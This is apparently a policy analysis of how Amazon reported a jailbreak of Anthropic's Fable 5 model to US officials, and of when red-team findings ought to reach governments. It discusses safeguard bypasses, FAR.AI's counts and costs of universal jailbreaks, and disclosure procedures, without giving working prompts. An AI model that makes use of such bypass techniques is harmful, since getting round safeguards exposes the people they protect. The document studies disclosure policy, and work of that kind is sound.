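Amazon says governments also ask large cloud providers for this kind of advice. The claim serves Amazon's interests, but it is plausible, because a company that hosts models from several developers can compare them and sees attacks on its customers that no single developer would see. A private conversation lets an official ask how sure the researchers are, and lets an executive mention a suspicion before anyone has enough evidence for a report.

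That last advantage disappears if the official treats a suspicion as an established fact.

### Power to act, but no means of testing

Testing AI models is not the Treasury's job, so Bessent could judge Jassy's credibility much more easily than the severity of the jailbreak. Jassy ran a technically capable company that stood to lose money if Anthropic got into trouble, so it was reasonable to believe him. But even if Jassy was completely honest, Bessent couldn't have learned from him whether a small, cheap model like Haiku 4.5 could do the same work unless Amazon's researchers had tried it.

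CAISI could have found out, but none of the main accounts reports that it tested the technique before the order went out.

Without test results, officials had to rely more on what they already thought of the companies. Their remarks to Axios suggest that this counted against Anthropic. One official said that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic a chance when everyone else called it "a bad actor", but were now having doubts. The same official said "They screwed us" and that Anthropic had taken "the wrong fork" every time. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company and the administration seemed to speak different languages. Axios concluded that officials had used a blunt instrument because of personality differences and because the government was struggling to keep up with the technology.

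Officials can fairly consider a company's attitude, because a company that dismisses a warning may be slow to fix the problem. One source complained of a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic released Fable. Other complaints had nothing to do with the model. People in the administration objected to Moussouris's politics and noticed that Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA whom Trump had fired, had celebrated her. Axios describes these objections as a reaction to what happened after the models went offline, so they can't explain the order, but they may have made the negotiations harder.

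The officials spoke anonymously and after the event, when they had a decision to defend, and the White House denied that the earlier Pentagon dispute had played any part. Still, a striking amount of their explanation was about Anthropic's manners. A formal procedure could make officials write down a reason that concerned the model, though it wouldn't stop them from disliking a company.

Private contacts also favour companies that can reach a cabinet secretary by phone. A small testing group like FAR.AI would probably have had to use the ordinary channels, even to report a worse jailbreak. One person told Axios that the ultimate effect of the order would be that "companies will not screw with the White House". If that is right, a developer has a reason to spend more effort on its relations with officials, which would not make its models safer.

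The call may also make developers more wary of cloud providers. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Anthropic kept working with Amazon, but another developer might give a provider's red team less time with an unreleased model if the results could reach a cabinet secretary the same day.

### Amazon's financial stake

Amazon had far more money at stake in Anthropic than an ordinary business partner would. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives figures from the two companies' filings for how much Amazon has invested and how much Anthropic has promised to spend. Fortune (2026) gives the value of Amazon's stake on 31 March, and INDmoney, an investment site that cites Amazon's June filing, gives its value on 30 June.

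| | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Money Amazon had invested | $18 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| Further investment still available under a financing agreement | $15 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| Value of Amazon's stake on paper | $74.2 billion | 31 March 2026 |
| Value of Amazon's stake on paper | $190.4 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| Minimum that Anthropic must spend on AWS | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |

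About half of Amazon's stake in Anthropic is convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and the rest is preferred stock. When Jassy called Bessent, the latest published value of the stake was $74.2 billion, but that was already much too low. It was based on the $380 billion valuation of Anthropic that investors had agreed in February, and by early June they had valued the company at $965 billion. Several outlets reported in June that Amazon had invested $13 billion in total, which appears to leave out one of the two $5 billion share purchases it made that quarter.

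INDmoney estimates that Amazon owns nearly 20% of Anthropic, although Amazon hasn't disclosed a percentage. The stake gives Amazon very little control because its preferred stock carries no votes. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) reports that this arrangement has usually kept similar deals out of formal merger review. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that its business partners will mostly hold non-voting shares and that a company run by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Jassy therefore couldn't have used Amazon's shares to make Anthropic fix or withdraw Fable 5.

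Amazon also competes with Anthropic. It trains its own Nova models, and EconoTimes notes that the prospectus treats Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors as well as cloud providers. Amazon also earns money from Anthropic's rivals. It announced with its first-quarter results that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of capacity on its Trainium AI chips, compared with up to five for Anthropic. By late October, Amazon had added GPT-6 Astra and two OpenAI models built for cybersecurity to Bedrock (Amazon, 2026).

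These interests can conflict. An investor wants Anthropic to do well and might keep quiet about a flaw, while a competitor might exaggerate one. In July 2024, three US senators raised nearly the opposite concern about Amazon's investment to the one people raised in 2026. They objected, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Wyden (2024), that Amazon had hired about two-thirds of the staff of Adept, a start-up that competed with Anthropic, while holding a large investment in Anthropic. They also warned that conflicts can arise when a start-up depends on a larger competitor's cloud infrastructure, which fairly describes Anthropic's position at AWS.

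### Did Amazon mean to hurt Anthropic?

Nobody has shown that Amazon had an improper motive. Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* suggests several, but only as speculation.

One possible motive for Amazon is resentment. In April it promised Anthropic up to $25 billion more, and within a month Anthropic had reportedly committed $200 billion to Google's cloud and arranged to rent a data centre from SpaceX. But the prospectus figures suggest Amazon had less reason for resentment. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with AWS, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Shutting down Fable 5 also wouldn't have cancelled the Google contract.

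Gizmodo also points out that Amazon and Google both make chips that they want AI companies to use. But the shutdown gave Anthropic no obvious reason to choose Amazon's chips, and may have given it a reason to rely on Amazon less. Another suggestion is that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI agent for finding and repairing software flaws, but Gizmodo doubted that Amazon expected to win that market by briefly blocking Anthropic.

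A wish to please the administration is a somewhat better explanation, because Amazon sells cloud services to the government and officials later praised their source as a trusted partner, but this is also a guess. The innocent explanation is that Jassy was worried about attacks on Amazon and its customers. Amazon's prompt warning to Anthropic supports that explanation, but it is still a guess.

The shutdown hurt Amazon. Amazon said in April that more than 100,000 customers ran Claude models on AWS. None of them could use Fable 5 for about 18 days. Cloud marketplaces, including Amazon's, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A longer ban could also have reduced the value of Amazon's stake just before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

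But these losses were probably small for a company of Amazon's size. Customers could still use older Claude models, or other companies' models on Bedrock. The Journal reports that Anthropic has to pay its main cloud commitments "regardless of actual usage". For the quarter that included most of the shutdown, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion in pre-tax gains, mainly from Anthropic. Those gains probably reflect the price investors had agreed before the shutdown, so they don't show that it was harmless. Amazon hasn't said how much revenue it lost while Fable 5 was offline.

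People tend to believe someone who speaks against their own interest, and with some reason. Amazon's losses make it more likely that Jassy was sincere, but they don't make the jailbreak more serious. He reportedly raised the jailbreak on a call about something else, which is slight evidence against a deliberate plan.

If Amazon thought Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell, it could also have tried to hold the model back on Bedrock, as Microsoft had done with Grok 4. None of the main accounts reports that it did so before the order. Perhaps Amazon considered the finding less urgent than the government did, or its contract with Anthropic made this difficult, or it ran out of time.

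### What antitrust law allows

Even if Jassy had wanted to hurt Anthropic, the call would probably not have broken US antitrust law. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, companies have wide freedom to ask the government for things that harm their competitors.

In the first case, decided in 1961, railroads had run a partly deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hold back the trucking industry. The Court ruled that this did not violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, even if the railroads' only aim was to destroy the truckers as competitors. It reasoned that a government that acts for the public has to be able to hear what people want, and it didn't think Congress had meant to punish political activity.

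The second case, from 1965, is closer to Jassy's call because it involved a cabinet member. A miners' union and several large coal companies had allegedly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that smaller companies would struggle to pay. The Court said that joint efforts to influence officials don't violate the antitrust laws, even when they are meant to eliminate competition. So the other companies that called officials about Fable 5 would probably be protected too, even if they had coordinated their calls with Amazon.

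The protection has limits:

- It doesn't cover a sham, in which a company uses the government's process itself as the weapon and doesn't care about the result. A company might, for example, file baseless objections to a rival's licence just to cause delay. Someone who really wants officials to act isn't running a sham, whatever the motive.
- Lies may fall outside it. The Supreme Court has been stricter about false statements in court-like proceedings than in politics, and lower courts disagree about where to draw the line. A call to a cabinet secretary looks more like politics. But knowingly telling a federal official a material falsehood can be a crime under a separate law.
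- It covers the request to the government, but not every private agreement that goes with it. If several cloud providers had agreed to stop selling Claude until Anthropic cut its prices, they couldn't have defended the boycott by pointing out that they had also called Bessent.

There is no public evidence of a sham, a lie or a boycott in the Fable 5 case. Contract duties still apply under the doctrine, so a call to officials that is safe under antitrust law could still breach a confidentiality agreement.

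### Which remedies would have helped?

A large cloud provider can't easily avoid these conflicts, because it tests the same models that it sells, invests in and competes with. But it can make its private warnings easier to check, starting with a written summary. For many kinds of pending decisions, the Federal Communications Commission already requires anyone who lobbies it privately to file a summary of the conversation within two business days, so that opponents can read it and respond.

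Jassy could have sent Bessent and Anthropic a one-page summary of the jailbreak on the evening of the call, stating what the researchers asked, what Fable 5 produced, what people did by hand, and which other models they had tried. The summary would have had to stay confidential, and it could have left out the exact prompts in case of a leak. It would also have made clear whether he was warning about one model or all of them. Executives might speak a little less freely if they had to send such summaries, though a summary would need to cover only the finding.

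Amazon should also have told Anthropic that it was going to officials. There is no account of Amazon mentioning the government when it reported the jailbreak. If Amazon had told it on Thursday, Anthropic could have started that night on the comparisons with other models that it published on 30 June. It could also have considered a temporary pause before anyone gave it a deadline. Giving notice would have had little downside for Amazon. A finder may sometimes have to speak to officials first, for example if it suspects the developer of a crime, but not for an ordinary jailbreak.

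Declaring interests would probably have made less difference in June, because Amazon's investment was public and Bessent almost certainly knew about it. A declaration is more useful for less visible interests, such as a competing security product or a government contract under negotiation, and for officials who hear about the finding second-hand. Even with a declaration, an official who knows that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it can't calculate how far to discount what Jassy says. Amazon could reduce the problem by having its security chief make such reports instead of the executive who also oversees its business with Anthropic.

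Independent reproduction best addresses doubts about Amazon's motives, because if CAISI gets the same result, it hardly matters what Amazon wanted. But repeating the experiment would only have confirmed that Fable 5 answered the request, which Anthropic didn't deny. CAISI would also have needed to compare other models and try harder code. The comparison might have taken a day, since the prompts were simple and the models were available, but writing and running harder tests could have taken much longer.

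Officials can't always wait for test results, particularly if an attack is under way. They could ask the developer to pause the model briefly while the testers work. If the developer refuses, they could issue an order that expires within days unless the tests support it, so that a phone call alone can't keep a model offline for weeks.

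## What test should decide whether a finding goes to officials?

A finder should go to officials when the officials could probably prevent more harm than they would cause by overreacting. That depends on how dangerous the finding is, how quickly the developer will fix it, and which officials hear about it. People hold four main positions on when to tell officials, and they disagree mostly about how far to trust developers and governments.

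### Tell the government of any serious finding at once

None of the companies in the Fable 5 dispute has publicly defended this as a general rule for jailbreaks. China's two-day rule for software flaws comes close to it, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon drew a similar lesson in Australia, that it is better to inform officials even with partial information. Amazon acted similarly in June, although it told Anthropic first.

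The best argument for this position is that the government may know things the finder doesn't. Amazon's researchers could see how Fable 5 answered their requests, but they couldn't know, as an intelligence agency might, whether a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service was already using the same technique. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A cloud provider is unlikely to learn of such training on its own.

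Early notice also stops the developer from controlling the timetable. A developer has commercial reasons to decide that a flaw in its own product is minor, and a finder who waits for the developer's assessment may wait a long time.

The number of serious findings is a problem for a strict rule. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the testing group that Gleave runs, its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity or chemical weapons. They found 448 of these in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under a strict rule, this one project would have sent officials almost 700 reports.

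A supporter could reply that FAR.AI would sensibly send one report about each model, and that officials can ignore whatever doesn't worry them. But officials need people who can test the jailbreaks to know what should worry them, so the reply supports reporting to a technical body much more than calling a minister.

### Tell the developer first, and escalate after a deadline

This is close to standard practice in software security, except that the finder's last resort there is usually to publish the finding. The people who signed the June open letter to Lutnick wanted future rules to give developers time to fix problems, which fits this position.

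Only the developer can repair the model, and every additional recipient could leak the technique. The deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a paper on the economics of bug bounties, summarises research by Arora and colleagues showing that software makers release patches faster when a flaw becomes public. *FLARE-AI* cites the same research as evidence that outside reports speed up repairs. In related theoretical work, the best deadline is short enough to keep the maker from delaying but long enough to reduce the risk of a bad patch.

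Reporting a finding to officials may now be an even stronger threat than publishing it, because a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic would probably prefer an embarrassing blog post to a call from the Commerce Department.

However, any attackers who already have the technique can use it before the deadline, while the developer is still disputing its severity. Some developers may not reply, as Barton-Cooper found when he wrote to SpaceXAI.

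A finder can prevent much of the delay by setting two deadlines, a short one for a useful reply and a longer one for the fix. A developer then gains a day at most by ignoring the report. Deadlines don't help when an attack is already under way, so even people who favour telling the developer first usually need an exception for emergencies.

### Tell a technical body at the same time as the developer

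Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold a version of this position, since the independent organisation they propose would notify developers and governments at the same time. The desk that CNAS proposes at CAISI and the NSA would also allow it, although CNAS doesn't specify when to notify the developer.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a partly automated way to decide who receives a finding. Finders would send reports to a disclosure centre, which would pass each one to subscribers according to its tags, such as the model or the type of harm. Meta could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to every report with consequences for cybersecurity. The finder wouldn't have to decide whether to tell officials, though someone would still have to tag the reports accurately.

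With this approach, testers can check the finding while the developer works on a fix, and the developer no longer judges its own product alone. CNAS wants the testers to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. These meetings would help the testers assess new reports, because they would already know which jailbreaks were routine.

But CAISI is part of the department that issued the Fable 5 order, so a developer might reasonably see little difference between telling CAISI and telling Lutnick.

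There is still some difference, because Lutnick would hear about the finding from people who could say which tests they had and hadn't run. That makes a needless shutdown less likely but doesn't rule it out. An independent organisation would add more distance, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that it notify the government anyway.

### Escalate only for active or imminent harm

Intel reasoned roughly this way about Meltdown and Spectre, and most US and European reporting laws apply only after someone has suffered harm or an attacker has used a flaw.

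Once an attack is under way, officials can do things that no developer can, such as arresting the attackers or warning other likely victims. They also have much better evidence, because there are victims and records. Before an attack, officials can do little about a jailbreak except put pressure on the developer. Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the government should concentrate on hardening computer systems instead of policing whether a model exists. Officials could work on hardening systems without knowing the details of any particular jailbreak.

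The weakness is that the finder may learn of the harm too late to prevent it. Attackers try to hide, and the first visible sign may be a hospital that can't open its patient records.

A company that hosts a model can search stored prompts for earlier signs, at least when the jailbreak's wording is unusual. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks and stop successful attacks. The finder can also interpret "imminent" broadly enough to cover a universal jailbreak posted on a public website, since somebody will probably use it soon.

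### A simple cost model

All four positions give sensible advice in some cases and bad advice in others. A rough formula helps to separate the cases. Telling officials immediately is worth it if

**p × h × T × r > q × c**

- **p** is the chance that attackers have the technique, or soon will, and that it is severe.
- **h** is the harm they would do per day if so.
- **T** is the number of days the finder saves by telling officials now instead of leaving the matter to the developer.
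- **r** is the share of the harm that officials could prevent during those days.
- **q** is the chance that officials cause a needless shutdown.
- **c** is the cost of that shutdown.

The left side of the formula is the average harm that officials would prevent, and the right side is the average harm they would cause by overreacting. The figures below are invented to illustrate it.

| | Narrow finding | Universal jailbreak in use |
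|---|---|---|
| p | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| h | $50 million a day | $500 million a day |
| T | 7 days | 7 days |
| r | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Harm prevented, on average** | **$3.5 million** | **$1.4 billion** |

The narrow finding has a 2% chance of $50 million in daily harm, so the expected harm is $1 million a day, or $7 million over a week. Officials could prevent half of that.

| | Official likely to overreact | Technical body |
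|---|---|---|
| q | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| c | $500 million | $200 million |
| **Cost of overreaction, on average** | **$100 million** | **$2 million** |

A needless shutdown does less harm if the finding goes to the technical body, because its testers would probably notice the mistake sooner and the model would be offline for less time.

Whether to report the narrow finding depends on who would receive it. The finder should tell the technical body, because that would prevent $3.5 million of harm and risk $2 million. It should not tell the official who is likely to overreact, because that would risk $100 million to prevent the same $3.5 million of harm. With the universal jailbreak, telling either is clearly better than telling neither.

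The case for reporting the narrow finding to the technical body is close. If p were 1% instead of 2%, the benefit would fall to $1.75 million and the finder should leave the matter to the developer. Calling the other official would be justified only if p were at least 57%.

Telling the more powerful official can be better when the official acts faster. Suppose the technical body takes two days longer to act, so that T is five instead of seven. For the universal jailbreak, telling the technical body then prevents $1 billion in harm at an average cost of $2 million. Telling the official prevents $1.4 billion at a cost of $100 million, which is better by about $300 million. A finder that always told the technical body would do badly in the worst emergencies.

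T also depends on the developer. If the developer would pause the model within a day, telling officials about the narrow finding saves at most one day and prevents only $500,000 in harm. If the developer would ignore the report for a month, telling officials prevents $15 million in harm. The finder often doesn't know how quickly the developer will act, but it can find out with little effort by setting a short deadline.

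The share of harm that officials can prevent, r, depends on what attackers could use instead. FAR.AI spent about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about $278 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost of breaking either above $14,200. FAR.AI used fairly basic attacks, so a more skilled team might succeed. But if a jailbroken Fable 5 is no more useful to attackers than a jailbroken Grok, switching off Fable prevents almost no harm, because they can use the cheaper target. If it has hacking skills that no other available model has, attackers can't replace it, and r is much higher.

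### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures harm in dollars, which works badly for deaths. A cloud provider has no particular authority to decide how many deaths would justify a shutdown, although governments do put a money value on lives when they write safety rules. The provider could reasonably report a credible and immediate threat to life to the authorities without applying the formula. The three US state laws on AI incidents similarly require developers to notify an authority within 24 hours in such cases.

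It also leaves out trust between companies. A red team that loses developers' trust may get less access and find fewer flaws next time. Developers may also tell the government less. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned of this after the Fable 5 order. These losses come later and affect other findings, so a finder who considers one case at a time will tend to ignore them. But officials will stop trusting a provider if they discover it has kept serious flaws from them.

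A private report can leak, too, which would increase p. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, cites earlier research which found that publishing a software flaw and releasing a patch for it each increase attacks in the short run. A confidential report shouldn't have this effect, but it might if it reaches the newspapers.

The biggest practical problem is that the finder rarely has a good estimate of p. Software security has some data. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) measured how often a second person found the same flaw in the Chromium or Firefox browser before developers fixed it. The Glasswing study reports that attackers exploited about 1.6% of the vulnerabilities it counted in Chinese products. For every published software flaw, defenders can also look up a daily estimate of the chance that someone will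 exploit it in the next 30 days.

Nobody appears to publish similar figures for jailbreaks. Developers could produce some by counting how often different people submit the same technique. Until they do, a finder might start from the software figures, but jailbreaks could easily be much more or less likely than software flaws to attract attackers.

Sometimes it's enough to know the earliest date attackers could be ready. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers can't predict when, or whether, attackers will discover a flaw, but know it would take them at least nine months. Those researchers can safely give the maker several weeks. Amazon couldn't count on any such delay with Fable 5, because an attacker could have stumbled on similar wording the same afternoon.

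A finder can also compare p with the thresholds for reporting instead of estimating it precisely. With the invented figures for the narrow finding, telling the technical body is justified if p is above about 1%, and calling the official who is likely to overreact is justified if p is above 57%. Both decisions are the same whether p is 2% or 5%. The finder can usually judge with some confidence whether p is above 57%, even when it is hard to judge whether p is above 1%.

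### A procedure for the finder

The steps below combine parts of all four positions. They are written for a cloud provider that has its own red team and tests models from several developers.

1. **Reproduce the finding.** A colleague who wasn't involved should follow written instructions and get the same result, using the same kind of access as a customer. The team should record how often the technique works and which steps people did by hand.

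2. **Compare it with other models.** The team should give the same task to older and cheaper models, first with no attempt to bypass anything. If they do it just as well, the capability gain is probably zero. The team should then try a harder task, one that the weaker models fail.

3. **Notify the developer.** This should happen as soon as the finding has been reproduced, without waiting for the comparisons. The report should contain the prompts, the answers, the model's version and the platform. If the provider might go to officials, it should say so and give a date.

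4. **Set a deadline by severity.** There are no agreed deadlines for jailbreaks, so the times in the table below are only suggestions.

5. **Choose the recipient.** The provider should pick the least powerful body that can do what is needed. If it needs a second opinion, that is CAISI. If someone is breaking into computers, it is the police and CISA, which can warn other targets. A minister who can restrict the model comes last, unless the attack is under way and the developer won't act.

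6. **Write down the evidence and the interests.** The developer and the officials should get the same short summary, including what the team hasn't tested and what the provider stands to gain or lose.

7. **Follow up.** The provider should test the developer's fix. It should also send officials any later results, especially those that make the finding look less serious, and tell them if their response goes further than the evidence supports.

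| What the tests show | Time before officials hear | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| Other available models do the same without a bypass | No escalation | The developer only |
| A gain on one narrow task, or an unclear result | One week for the developer to reproduce the finding and propose a fix | CAISI, if the developer doesn't respond adequately |
| A large gain on many tasks, with no sign of use by attackers | None for CAISI, and 24 hours for officials who can restrict the model | CAISI at the same time as the developer |
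| Attackers are using it, or lives are in immediate danger | None | The developer, the police, CISA and CAISI |

In the last case, the provider should tell everyone on the list what it knows and what it doesn't without waiting to finish the comparisons, and it should keep testing. It can also suspend suspicious accounts on its own platform, which most other finders can't do.

### The Fable finding on Anthropic's account

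Amazon's finding passes the first step because Anthropic agrees that the technique worked. Anthropic also says that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, which puts the finding in the first row of the table. Under this test, Amazon would have told Anthropic, Anthropic would have improved its classifier in the ordinary way, and Jassy would have had no reason to mention the finding to Bessent.

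The formula gives the same answer. An attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used Claude Opus 4.8 for the same job, so r would have been close to zero. If r had been 0.05 and the other figures for a narrow finding had stayed the same, telling officials would have prevented $350,000 in harm, too little to justify the $2 million average cost of telling even the technical body.

This result relies on tests that Anthropic published on 30 June, almost three weeks after Jassy's call. Amazon's researchers had tried their requests on at least one older Claude model, according to Moussouris, but Amazon hasn't said what it knew on 11 June about other companies' models. If it didn't know, the finding belonged in the second row, as an unclear result. Amazon should then have given Anthropic a week and run more comparisons in the meantime. If Anthropic had dismissed the finding, Amazon could have gone to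 CAISI.

No one has published the harder test in step 2 either, so the answer in the first row is provisional even if Anthropic's account is accurate.

### The Fable finding on the administration's account

Sacks gave the administration's account in a post reported by Tom's Hardware. He said a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards that keep ordinary customers from using the unrestricted model, and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5.

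If that is right, and the comparisons had confirmed a large gain, the finding belonged in the third row. Amazon would have told Anthropic and CAISI together on Thursday. Anthropic would have had until Friday to pause the model or show that the testers were wrong. If it had done neither, officials with the power to restrict Fable 5 would have heard about the finding on Friday evening. An order might have arrived only slightly later than the real one, but CAISI would have had a day to test the technique first.

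However, Amodei's refusal doesn't justify Jassy's call. Sacks says Amodei refused a request from the administration, and Herrera and Nolan report that the administration contacted Anthropic on Friday, after Jassy had spoken to Bessent. Amazon could have escalated because Anthropic wouldn't act only if Anthropic had rejected Amazon's own report by Thursday, and no such rejection appears in the main accounts.

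The administration's better argument is about the size of the danger. If the technique gave attackers Mythos's abilities, h might be as high as in the invented universal case, $500 million a day. With T at seven days and r at 0.5, calling an official who is likely to overreact is then better than telling no official if p is above about 6%, so an official could want the call without thinking the worst case is likely.

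But telling a technical body is even better when p is fairly low. If the body is two days slower, the direct call becomes the better choice only when p is above about 20%. If p were 30%, for example, the call would be worth $425 million after subtracting the cost of overreaction, and the report to the technical body would be worth $373 million.

So even if the administration was right about the stakes, Jassy needed a reason on Thursday to think the chance of serious misuse was quite high, or that CAISI would be very slow. Amazon hasn't publicly given a reason for believing either. The officials he spoke to first could have asked CAISI to start testing that night, and Jassy could have suggested it when they sent him to Bessent.
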